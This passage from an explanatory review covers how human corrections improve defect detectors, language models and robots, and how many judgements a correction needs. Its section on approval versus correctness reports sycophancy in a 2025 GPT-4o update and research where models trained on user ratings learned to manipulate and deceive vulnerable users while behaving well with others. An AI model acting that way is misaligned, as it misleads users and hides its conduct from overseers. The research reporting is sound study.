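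The saving therefore comes almost entirely from about 16 defective brushes that the detector had flagged correctly. The program could skip them because it chose images by their true labels, but an inspector can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without judging it. Judging the 7.6 false alarms and 16 correct alarms would take about 24 judgements, or 81% of the pool. The inspector would not see the five misses at first, but by the end every defective brush in the pool scored above every normal one, so the detector would flag those five as well. The total would then be about 29 judgements, which leaves no saving.

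This calculation is harsh on the method in one respect, because most of the benchmark's toothbrushes are defective, while defects are rare on a real line. On the bracket line, a threshold that flags a tenth of sound parts would produce 990 false alarms a day and at most 100 correct ones. The inspector would find eight false alarms among the first nine or so flagged brackets, all of which need judging anyway. For a factory, the number of confirmed false alarms needed to improve the detector is more useful than the 43%. For toothbrushes it was about eight, and one or two of them produced nearly all of the gain.

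The harder categories seem to need more judgements for less improvement. For capsules, the program judged 80 of the roughly 92 images in the pool and closed 37% of the gap. Only about 16 of the 92 are normal, and the program used each image at most once, so at least 64 of its judgements were on missed defects. An inspector who sees only flagged parts would never have seen those, and correcting missed defects had not helped with toothbrushes. The program also used known normal images from the pool to set the threshold and the gate. A factory with only ten verified parts would have to find and verify more before it could do the same.

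### A weak detector to begin with

Abbas and colleagues write that PatchCore's best published result, an AUROC of 99.6%, requires three large networks, and that smaller versions score several points lower. Their version averages 93.4%. But Roth and colleagues report 99.0% with a single network of the same type, the same image size and the same 1% of patches. They reached 100% on toothbrushes and 99.7% on metal nuts, the two categories where corrections later helped most.

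Abbas and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker version because a nearly perfect detector leaves little to correct. Averaging nine distances may explain much of the difference. The selection procedure keeps stored patches far apart, so a normal patch can have one close neighbour in the bank and eight distant ones, and the average makes it look abnormal. Adding 784 patches from a similar picture would fix this, but so would using only the nearest distance.

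The same doubt applies to the new production line. With ten normal images and no corrections, Roth and colleagues reached 93.6% when they kept a tenth of the patches. Abbas and colleagues kept a hundredth, started at 77.8% and reached 88.3% after corrections. The two studies divided the test images differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide. A factory with ten good parts would do better to start by building the bank as Roth and colleagues did, which requires no judgements. Abbas and colleagues did not test whether corrections would improve that stronger detector.

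### The damage from one wrong "fine"

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that their results are an upper bound because their simulated operator makes no errors, and that errors would do the most harm on a new line. There, if the operator wrongly judges one defective image to be fine, that image can supply 91% of the patches in the bank.

The simulation also could not produce this mistake, because its simulated operator never reviewed correct alarms. A defect is stored as normal only when someone presses "fine" on a part that the detector rightly flagged. If an inspector reviews the 21 defective toothbrushes in the pool and has a 2% chance of wrongly passing each one, the chance of at least one wrong "fine" is 1 − 0.98²¹, or 35%.

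Most patches in an image of a defective part are normal and harmless to store. If the defect covers a twentieth of the image, about 39 patches show it. Those are enough to hide the next defect of that type, because PatchCore compares a new part only with the nearest stored patches. For the same reason, a large bank offers less protection than Abbas and colleagues suggest when they point out that one wrong image makes up only a few per cent of a mature bank of nearly 12,000 patches. The small share limits how much the image harms the detection of other types of defect, but the next scratch of the same shape will still closely match stored patches.

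Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoftPatch*, found that when defective images get into a PatchCore bank, the detector accepts similar defects as normal but often still catches others. They name human misjudgement as one cause of such contamination. Their method compares each patch with those at the same position in other images and discards the patches that stand out most. It keeps the rest of each image and weights the stored patches so that any remaining doubtful ones have less influence.

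The novelty gate rejects patches that resemble the existing bank and admits those that look new. If someone passes a defective part by mistake, the new-looking patches include the defect, so the gate keeps out redundant patches but not wrongly labelled ones. Adding the SoftPatch filter, which removes patches that stand out, would not easily solve this, because a rare but harmless sheen stands out just as a defect does. The filter also relies on clean images far outnumbering bad ones, and ten images give it little to compare against. On a new production line, getting a second person's opinion before each addition to the bank would be safer than using either the gate or the filter.

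### Moving only the threshold

The method in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* changes only the threshold. Its advantage over editing the bank is a mathematical guarantee that limits the false positive rate, which corresponds to the miss rate on the bracket line.

The procedure starts with a threshold so strict that people judge every item. As they confirm more abnormal items, the software estimates what share of them each possible threshold would let through. Once it has loosened the threshold, people judge every flagged item and, with probability p, each item that passes. If p is 0.2, each abnormal item found among those that passed counts as five, because people check only about one in five of them. Suppose people find 95 abnormal items among the flagged ones and one among the passed items they check. The follow-up by Yamada and colleagues divides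 the weighted count of missed items by the weighted count of all abnormal items, here 5/(95 + 5), and so estimates a miss rate of 5%.

An estimate from so few cases could be too low by luck, so the software adds a safety margin. For scores that rise with abnormality, as on the bracket line, the update rule is to choose the highest threshold for which

estimated miss rate + margin ≤ α

where α is the highest miss rate the factory will accept. The margin is

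√( (3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)] )

Here N is the number of abnormal items found so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The factor c equals 1 while people judge every item and grows with the share of abnormal items that come from the random checks. The margin is roughly proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes about four times as many abnormal items.

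The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate stays at or below α at all times after a start-up period. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for a single check of the data, but the software checks after every item, and the double logarithm in the formula accounts for this. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that abnormal items keep coming from the same distribution. It still holds if the normal items or the proportion of abnormal items change, because the miss rate depends only on the distribution of abnormal items.

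This correction needs a large number of judgements. In simulations with α at 5%, the threshold could first move after 1,770 items when a fifth of them were abnormal, and after 14,167 when one in 40 was. Both totals contain about 354 abnormal items. If the bracket line, where one bracket in 100 is defective, needed the same number of abnormal items, inspectors would have to examine about 35,400 brackets by hand, or three and a half days of output, before the camera could pass any.

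Even these figures rest on a smaller margin than the theorem requires. The researchers replaced its constants with lower ones tuned on simulated coin tosses. With the same settings and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the formula above would require more than 16,000 abnormal items. The lower margin kept the miss rate under 5% in the experiments where the data stayed the same, but these tests don't prove that it always will.

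When a new type of abnormal item appears, the miss rate can exceed the limit until the software adjusts. Using only the most recent abnormal items shortens this period, but with fewer items the margin stays wide and people have to judge more of the normal ones.

### What each method can repair

Moving the threshold does not change the AUROC. If brackets with a harmless sheen score higher than brackets with a fine crack, no threshold will pass the first and stop the second. Yamada and colleagues retrain the scoring function, a small network on top of frozen features, at first after every 100 new abnormal items and later less often. For one common starting score, this increased the share of normal inputs that pass without review by more than 40% compared with moving the threshold alone. But the retrained score specialises in the abnormal items seen so far, and after a sudden change it initially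 let more new abnormal items through than the fixed score did.

| Problem on the line | Adding patches to the bank | Moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless new sheen sets off alarms | Can repair it if the new patches cover the sheen | Can stop the alarms only by letting more defects pass |
| Too many defects pass | Cannot repair it, and may make it worse | Can repair it, at the price of more false alarms |
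| Every patch looks normal but the arrangement is wrong, such as two swapped wires in a cable | Cannot repair it | Can catch it only by flagging many sound parts as well |
| Confirmed cases needed | About eight false alarms for toothbrushes | About 354 abnormal items for a 5% limit |

Using both together takes care, because every addition to the bank changes the scores the threshold depends on. Yamada and colleagues face the same problem whenever they retrain their scoring function. Their proof covers only a cautious variant that estimates the miss rate from items collected after the latest retraining, whereas their experiments reuse all earlier items. Under the cautious rule, changing the bank after every confirmed false alarm would restart the count each time, and it might never reach 354. A factory that wants the guarantee would do better to correct the bank in one early batch, check it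 on a held-out set, and leave it unchanged while people collect the abnormal items needed to set the threshold.

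## Can language models and robots be corrected by the people who use them?

A chatbot's user can explain in a sentence what went wrong, and a robot's operator can take the controls and show the right movement. Both can give more detail than an inspector correcting a defect detector, who can only press "fine" or "defect". These corrections often fix the task at hand, but it is harder to make the fix last and carry over to other tasks. A system that learns from people's approval can also get better at pleasing them without getting more things right.

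### Storing a correction and looking it up

The simplest method leaves the model frozen and keeps each correction as text. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built an early version around GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It works in five steps:

1. The model answers a question and adds how it understood it. Asked for a word similar to "good", it replies "wood" and adds that the question is about homophones, words that sound alike.
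2. The user notices the misunderstanding and explains that "similar" means similar in meaning.
3. The software stores the question together with this note.
4. For each later question, the software looks up the most similar stored question. If the two are close enough, it attaches the note to the new question.
5. The model answers the question with the note attached. Its instructions include a few worked examples that show how to use such notes.

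A user can recognize that a model has misunderstood a request without knowing the right answer. For example, someone who asks for a synonym because they can't think of one can still see that the model treated the request as one for a homophone.

In the tests, a program played the user. On questions about synonyms, antonyms and other word relations, GPT-3 understood 37% correctly without the notes and 98% with them. These questions covered only five relations, so a few notes applied to almost all later questions. Moral judgements were harder, in large part because the right note was difficult to find. For example, faking a time sheet and lying to one's parents about a party involve the same principle, but their descriptions share almost no words. Free-text notes raised the score on moral judgements from 34.4% to 45.2%, but only to 38.5% when the software found them with an ordinary comparison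 of sentences. In one failure, someone was glad to see on Instagram that a former girlfriend had become less pretty. The software retrieved a note about looking at people's social media, and the model judged the behaviour good.

Newer, more elaborate memory systems don't reliably do better than a plain search of past conversations. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 datasets that include legal, academic and everyday tasks. A language model played the users and criticised the answers to four fifths of the cases, and the rest were held out for testing. None of the three memory systems tested consistently beat the plain search. On tasks with short requests and long answers, a model with no memory did best. Ai and colleagues think this is because the systems were built to store facts, such as a user's profile, which are a different kind of knowledge from a record of what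 went wrong last time.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark with two models and six ways of storing feedback. With all six, both models scored lower on average than they did without feedback, although the gap was less than half a point for the two plain search methods. The results probably differ from MemPrompt's because MemPrompt's users kept asking the same few kinds of question, whereas a note about one legal summary may be of little use for the next.

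Even a relevant note may have no effect. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents using Mem0, one of the systems in MemoryBench, still violated 57.5% of the user preferences that applied to their tasks. In their own method, Zhou and colleagues turned each correction into a rule with a stated scope and let later corrections revise the rule. They then froze the rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. Their method had the lowest violation rate in all six comparisons, 3 to 42 percentage points lower than that of a competing memory system.

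A user can't reliably tell from a model's reply whether a correction has worked. In the coding tasks of *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work accordingly in only 86.4% of cases. In writing tasks, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction.

### When the stored note is wrong

Notes can also contain mistakes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an agent that derived the same rule from many separate tasks: keep fetching pages of results until one has fewer entries than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. A person rewrote the rule so that the agent sets the limit itself and keeps fetching until it gets an empty page. This raised the score on the harder tasks from 66.7 to 73.0. The software had ranked the faulty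 rule highly because it came up often, which is no evidence that it is true.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) tests corrections before storing them. Suppose someone asks a database for people aged at least 18 and the model writes "age > 18". The software runs the corrected query, "age >= 18", on the same data. If the result improves, the software can store the correction along with the condition for using it, so that a later request for people over 18 still produces "age > 18". This works well for database queries and code, where a program can check the result, but not for advice or essays.

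Users can also be wrong, and *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines assistants that save users' false claims in their notes and rely on them in later tasks. Taking a claim back in conversation helped little, lowering one assistant's failure rate on related tasks from 36.3% to 33.6%. Telling the assistant twice to edit its notes worked better. Failures across all follow-up tasks fell from 35.3% to 29.9%, even though about three quarters of the false claims remained in the notes. People who want to undo a correction therefore need direct access to the notes.

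### Training on single ratings

Developers can also use feedback to change the model's weights. The usual methods of preference training need a better and a worse answer to the same request, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues designed a training objective for these single ratings in *KTO* (2024). It is named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who studied how people weigh gains and losses.

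For every rated answer, the software first measures how the model's probability of giving that answer has changed since training began:

r = log (probability under the current model / probability under the original model)

It then computes a loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

- thumbs-up: loss = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- thumbs-down: loss = λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference point z₀ estimates how much the current model differs from the original on answers in general, and β sets how sharply the loss changes with r. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of mark counts.

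If β = 1, z₀ = 0 and both weights are 1, either mark gives a loss of 0.5 before training, when r is 0. If the model becomes twice as likely to give the answer, r rises to 0.69. The loss then falls to 0.33 for an answer with a thumbs-up and rises to 0.67 for one with a thumbs-down. Training therefore makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. The curve of σ flattens at both ends, so a single mark loses its influence once the probability has moved far enough.

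In the original experiments, this method did as well as or better than methods that need pairs. *SLIME* (2026) points out that it can also handle very unequal numbers of good and bad ratings. If users leave nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, developers can make λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down answers, nine times as large as λ_D, the weight on thumbs-up answers. The weights can't make up for users who never leave a rating. The formula also has no term for whether an answer is correct, so it raises the probability of a well-liked false answer as readily as a true one's.

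*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) turns feedback on each mistake into a small set of added weights, which the agent uses to retry the task and then keeps. Over three encounters with the same task, this nearly doubled the recovery rate compared with simply trying again.

### Does it help to know why the user was unhappy?

Many users never press a rating button but complain in their next message. A complaint can be more informative than a thumbs-down because it may explain what was wrong. Two studies differ on how useful that information is.

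Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took real conversations from the LMSYS and WildChat collections in which the user seemed dissatisfied. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, both with and without the user's complaint in the prompt. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on new answers from 20,000 conversations and tested them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer, harder questions from real users and allows negative scores.

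| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Showing the complaint improved three of the four results on short questions and worsened all four on hard ones. Liu and colleagues also tried KTO, using praise and complaints as the labels. It lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with one collection and to 24.3 with the other, while Mistral improved slightly with the first and substantially with the second. The poor results may be partly due to how they found the feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini search the conversations for it, and in a test against human labels, about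 four in ten of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback works and that the usual way of measuring it hides the benefit. They planted errors in a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions. One kind of error removed a crucial detail, such as the condition limiting a database command to inactive accounts, without which the command would delete every user. Two other models then revised the faulty answers, with and without a simulated complaint that explained the fix.

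The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, repaired 86.3% of the errors without the complaint and 95.6% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, repaired 49.2% without it and 80.8% with it. Telling the models only that something was wrong helped less, with repair rates of 89.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 59.5% for Qwen3-8B. In a test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, including the complaint raised the larger model's rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

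Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. They looked only at pairs where the revision made with feedback had solved the problem and the other had not. For the larger model's revisions, Gemini chose the better one in 54.6% of pairs with planted errors and 34% of pairs from real conversations. In the remaining pairs, it chose the worse revision or called a tie. It did better on the smaller model's revisions, at 80.9% and 54%. Their explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a fix it could not have found itself.

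The evidence from planted errors is strong because human reviewers largely agreed with the automated verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.24 for real complaints. The test on real complaints also favours feedback by design, because it measures whether a revision addresses the complaint. A model that has read the complaint will naturally do better at that, even when the user is mistaken.

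### Where the two studies conflict

Liu and colleagues also compared revised answers directly, and the blind spot in AI judges could explain those results. The revision made with the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the automated scorer was not shown the complaint, and 48% when it was. The blind spot explains the training results less well, because GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers to new questions, which nobody had complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train a model, so they have not tested their expectation that the benefit would carry over to training.

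A likelier reason for the losses on WildBench is that many complaints add a new requirement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan. A model trained to give the vegan recipe in response to the original request learns to add conditions that nobody has mentioned, which lowers its score on a test made up of detailed, explicit requests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out such cases in advance, which left only 47.9% of the complaints.

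Li and colleagues build their training method on this distinction. Their software splits each follow-up message into parts and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is a requirement for any valid answer to the original request, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. "Null" covers everything else, including new requests. In real conversations, only about a fifth of the parts were Fixes.

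The Fixes train one small set of added weights. The software shows the frozen model the correction and records the likely tokens and their probabilities at each point in the old answer. It then trains the added weights so that the model produces the same probabilities without the correction, with a penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour. The Specs train a second set of weights, which is used to check the finished answer and either leave it alone or propose a change. This second set changed fewer than one in five answers on every test.

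With MemoryBench's simulated feedback, the average score rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. A similar method that learned from whole messages scored 49.6 and 48.7, respectively. When Li and colleagues also trained the first set of weights on the Specs, Ministral's score dropped from 53.2 to 51.1, which fits the pasta explanation.

Real feedback produced smaller gains. Ministral improved by 3.8 points on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether a model followed explicit instructions, so a biased AI judge can't account for the gain. Its win rate against the answers originally logged in the conversations rose by only 1.1 points. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97% of the simulated tasks but in only 50% of the real ones, so results with simulated users probably overstate what developers can expect.

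| Study | What the feedback changed | Where the effect was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | One answer, with frozen weights | The same question | Repairs of planted errors rose by 9 and 32 points |
| Liu and colleagues | All weights, trained on revised answers | New questions | Mostly better on short questions, worse on hard ones |
| Li and colleagues | Added weights, trained on sorted feedback | New questions | Up 3 to 7 points with simulated feedback, less with real feedback |

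### Taking over from a robot

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. Many policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. If such a robot makes a small error, its gripper may end up in a position that no demonstration covers, and its next movement is likely to be worse. DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), a method from 2011, collects training examples in these situations. The robot acts, and an expert supplies the right action for the states it reaches. The developers add these examples to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat the process several times.

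In the original method, DAgger, the robot keeps control while the expert labels its actions, which is dangerous with a real machine. A later version, HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), lets the operator take over. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses a similar procedure to teach a robot to fold clothes. The operator watches the robot and takes full control when a fold goes wrong, then guides the cloth back to a state from which the robot can continue. The software records the camera images and the operator's actions only during the takeover. These recordings are added to the training set after each round.

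The handover itself needs care, because a sudden jump between the robot's last command and the operator's first could jerk the hand. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a solution for a robot hand with many joints. The software keeps the last five seconds of movement, and the operator picks a point in that window from which to take over. A display helps the operator match the robot's pose. Over the next two seconds, the hand receives a blend of two commands:

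command = (1 − α) × robot's last command + α × operator's current command

Here α rises steadily from 0 to 1. The training data contain the operator's own command throughout, because the blend only smooths the switch. Each training batch then mixes new corrections with older recordings.

Taking over a robot's controls gives it far more information than a rating does. At 20 commands per second, ten seconds of control would produce 200 examples, each paired with the right action, although neighbouring examples are nearly identical. After a thumbs-down on the failed fold, the robot would still have to work out which movement was wrong and what to do instead.

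Operators are more precise about some parts of a movement than others. Someone pushing a plug into a socket has to get the sideways position right but can approach at almost any speed. *BEE* (2026) therefore trains a model to predict how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent that correction would be in each direction. The robot's policy has to stay close to the human's corrections where they are consistent, but can search for something better by trial and error where they vary. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice data. It also needed the fewest human interventions on all three real tasks. This is strong evidence that human takeovers can correct a robot on a narrow task, but four tasks are too few to tell how far the skill carries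 over to others.

The main drawback is that an operator has to watch each robot all the time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a robot that alerts an expert when the measured force differs from the predicted force, so that one expert can supervise several robots. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) proposes replacing the human with coding agents that build the corrective behaviour themselves. DeMaVLA's developers use the falling rate of interventions as a sign that the robot needs less teaching, but the rate would also fall if the operator stopped paying attention.

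### When approval is mistaken for correctness

A robot's operator can see whether it has folded the shirt, but a chatbot's user often can't tell whether an answer is right. For example, simulated customers thanked Kongsilp's assistant for tasks it had failed. Training on such reactions rewards whatever earns approval, even when it is wrong.

User feedback was part of what went wrong with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that these changes, including a reward signal from users' ratings, together weakened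 the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company went with the users' reactions and has since called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval in training would do well on those.

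OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the damage came from the ratings, since several changes were released together. The wider evidence is also less settled than the GPT-4o case might suggest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how flawed human ratings can lead a model to favor agreement over accuracy. But *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that studies of preference training have had mixed results, partly because of how they measure sycophancy. Many count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. That number depends both on how much the objection influences the model and on how confident the model was in its first answer. Training after the initial stage mostly changes that confidence.

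Models can also learn to treat some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were open to manipulation, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Average ratings would not reveal this, and a random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including no vulnerable users. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this can happen but not how often it happens with real users.

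*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports a less dramatic effect that reaches more people. It examines how readily chatbots trained to be empathetic, with user satisfaction as the reward, side with users who are at fault. After training, the models could still distinguish these users from those in the right, but they sided with users on weaker grounds. This resembles lowering a detector's threshold without changing its AUROC. It happened even with users who explicitly asked for the opposite. The study also reproduced the targeting of particular users, but empathetic training usually lowered the threshold for everyone.

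Malicious users can also corrupt any feedback channel that they share with others, a risk that Madaan and colleagues acknowledged for MemPrompt.

### Safeguards against learning from the wrong feedback

Developers can filter feedback before a system learns from it, and filtering praise is as necessary as filtering complaints. Liu and colleagues found that some users praise a model for answering harmful requests it should have refused, so rewarding every praised answer would also reward those responses. Filters based on language models are imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of the decisions Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter made about whether a complaint applied to all users. Williams and Carroll used language models to screen out problematic answers during training, which helped in some settings but backfired in others, leading to subtler manipulation.

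A separate check of correctness, where one exists, is more reliable than user feedback. For an assistant that changes bookings, a program can check the database to see whether the booking changed, whatever the customer wrote afterwards. When no program can check the answer, developers can still test for known side effects of training on approval. OpenAI has said it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and block a release over behaviour problems, even if user trials look good. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes building such a limit into training. It derives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among those no more sycophantic than the model before preference training. This requires a good measure of sycophancy, and how to measure it is disputed.

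Developers can also update the weights more slowly than they collect feedback. Madaan and colleagues suggest using stored notes as a buffer between rounds of retraining, which might be a week or several months apart. A note can prevent a repeated mistake immediately, and someone can delete it if it is wrong. OpenAI plans to place more emphasis on long-term satisfaction and to add an optional test phase before some releases. The extra time helps only if developers use it to check something other than approval, because a model that flatters people can keep its good ratings for months.

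## How many judgements does a correction need?

The number of judgements a correction needs depends on how many values it has to set, how rare the error is, how often the judge is wrong, and how many other cases each judgement affects. In the simulation by Abbas and colleagues, about eight confirmed false alarms were enough to correct a toothbrush detector, while Cursor's engineers use billions of tokens for each update of Composer.

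### One threshold or many weights

Setting a single threshold takes few judgements if the scores separate the two classes perfectly. Suppose every bracket above some unknown score is defective and every bracket below it is sound. Once the inspector has judged a few brackets, the software can sort any new one that scores below a known sound bracket or above a known defective one. The inspector has to judge only the rest, and each judgement leaves fewer of those.

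*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method needs on average at most 2N ln(T + 1) answers, where N is the number of classes and T the number of cases. With two classes, the bound is 37 answers for a day's output of 10,000 brackets and 55 for a million brackets. No other method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

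Real scores overlap, which is why the threshold method with a guarantee needed about 354 abnormal items before it could move at all.

The number of judgements needed also rises steeply with the number of dimensions. When each case is described by d numbers, the same method sorts a new case only if it lies inside the region spanned by known examples of one class. The number of answers then grows at most in proportion to (log T)^d, and the examples cover little of the space until there are exponentially many of them. The text embeddings that Réveillard and colleagues tested have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions, so people could not realistically make enough judgements to trace the boundaries between classes.

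Correction is still possible in such spaces when the cases form well-separated clusters. The software can request human judgements until it has a good estimate of each cluster's centre, then assign every later case to the nearest centre. With N equally common clusters, the number of judgements needed is proportional to N log N, whatever the dimension of the space. Even this was too many for a test on questions from the website Quora, which fell into 1,103 clusters with only a few questions each.

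A correction needs enough judgements to distinguish a real pattern from chance features of a few conversations. This doesn't require a judgement for each of a large language model's billions of weights, because earlier training has set them to useful values.

### Finding rare errors

In a random audit, people judge cases drawn at random from everything the system handled. If the system got a share p of all cases wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 random cases without an error, an auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

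An audit that finds no errors shows that the error rate is probably below some limit, but it provides no examples of errors to learn from. If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, people have to judge 10,000 cases to find ten examples on average, and they still have a 46% chance of finding fewer than ten.

Kelebek, Hindel and colleagues (2026), in *Spotted*, measured how quickly an expert could compare pairs of wildlife photographs. The rate was 5.78 pairs a minute, or about ten seconds each. At that speed, the audits would take this long:

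| Aim of the audit | Random cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the error rate is below 1%, if no error turns up | 300 | 0.9 |
| Show that it is below 0.1%, if no error turns up | 3,000 | 8.7 |
| Expect ten examples of a 1-in-1,000 error | 10,000 | 28.8 |
| Have a 95% chance of at least ten examples | 15,700 | 45.3 |

On the bracket line, the camera passes 9,750 brackets a day, and 20 of them are defective. An inspector would have to examine about 4,875 passed brackets to expect to find ten missed defects, which would take 14 hours. The inspector would find ten false alarms among the first 15 or so flagged brackets, in less than three minutes.

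### When the judge is wrong

When errors are rare, the judge's mistakes also do more damage. Suppose 10,000 random cases contain ten errors, and the judge finds them all but also objects to 1% of the correct outputs. That produces about 100 mistaken objections, so about ten in every 11 corrections would be wrong. Judging more cases doesn't help, because the right and wrong corrections increase in proportion. But if a second judge with the same error rate reviewed the 110 objections and made independent mistakes, only about one mistaken objection would remain.

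When both answers are common, random mistakes mostly make the correction slower. If a judge has the same probability e of giving the wrong answer on every case, the difference between two options appears to be only 1 − 2e times its true size. Detecting it then takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many judgements, which is 1.6 times as many if the judge is wrong 10% of the time and 6.3 times as many at 30%. No number of judgements can correct for a judge who consistently misunderstands what counts as an error.

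### How far one answer reaches

The photographs in the *Spotted* study came from automatic cameras in Zimbabwe, and the researchers needed to know which showed the same animal. The 717 pictures of leopards form 256,686 pairs, but an expert doesn't have to compare them all. If pictures A and B show the same leopard, and so do B and C, the software infers that A and C match. Four answers can therefore link five pictures and settle all ten pairs among them.

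This reduced the work to about 11,000 comparisons when the pairs were ranked in a standard way, and to about 3,400 with the researchers' best method. Mistakes spread in the same way. If an expert wrongly matches a leopard that has five linked pictures with one that has eight, the software records 40 false matches.

The effect of a mark on a bracket is less certain. If a harmless sheen causes half of all false alarms, one good example of the sheen might prevent many of them, while an example of a one-off smudge might prevent none.

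### Does it help to choose the cases?

Kelebek and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. They ranked possible matches better by combining visual similarity with how fast an animal would have had to travel between the cameras. They also used active selection, in which the software selects the comparisons likely to be most informative. It grouped similar pictures into clusters, then selected the least similar pair within a cluster and the most similar pair from different clusters. When it ran out of such pairs, it returned to the highest-scoring ones.

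Together, these changes cut the number of comparisons by 69.2% for leopards and by 42.0% for one collection of spotted hyenas. At the measured speed, that would reduce the work from 31.8 to 9.8 hours for the leopards and from 37.4 to 21.7 hours for the hyenas.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the better ranking. In a larger hyena collection, combining it with active selection produced 4,070 more matches in 86 hours of simulated work than the standard ranking did. The better ranking alone produced only 500 fewer than the combination, so it accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain. It also did better than the standard rankings with active selection. When a ranking is poor, the clusters are poor too, and questions about their edges yield little information.

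A program supplied the answers from existing labels, so the savings assume an expert who never errs or slows down. The program also had the total number of matches and could stop once it had found them all, whereas a real expert would have to decide when to stop without that number.

Active selection helps least when people will eventually judge almost everything. In the memory-bank experiments, reviewing images in random order worked as well in the end as starting with the most uncertain ones, because the program reached nearly every error either way.

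### When is an expert worth the cost?

Asking an expert costs time, so it can be cheaper for a system to risk a wrong answer. In their experiments, Réveillard and colleagues gave the system 1 point for a correct guess, −1 for asking an expert and −10 for a wrong guess. If the chance of guessing correctly is p, guessing is better on average when

p − 10(1 − p) > −1

which means that p must exceed 9/11, or about 82%. With a penalty of −100 for a wrong guess, p would have to exceed 98%.

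The system doesn't know p, and it learns the right answer only when it asks. A system that guesses too readily will therefore get no information about its mistakes. An early question can be worth more than its value in this calculation, because the answer also helps with later cases.

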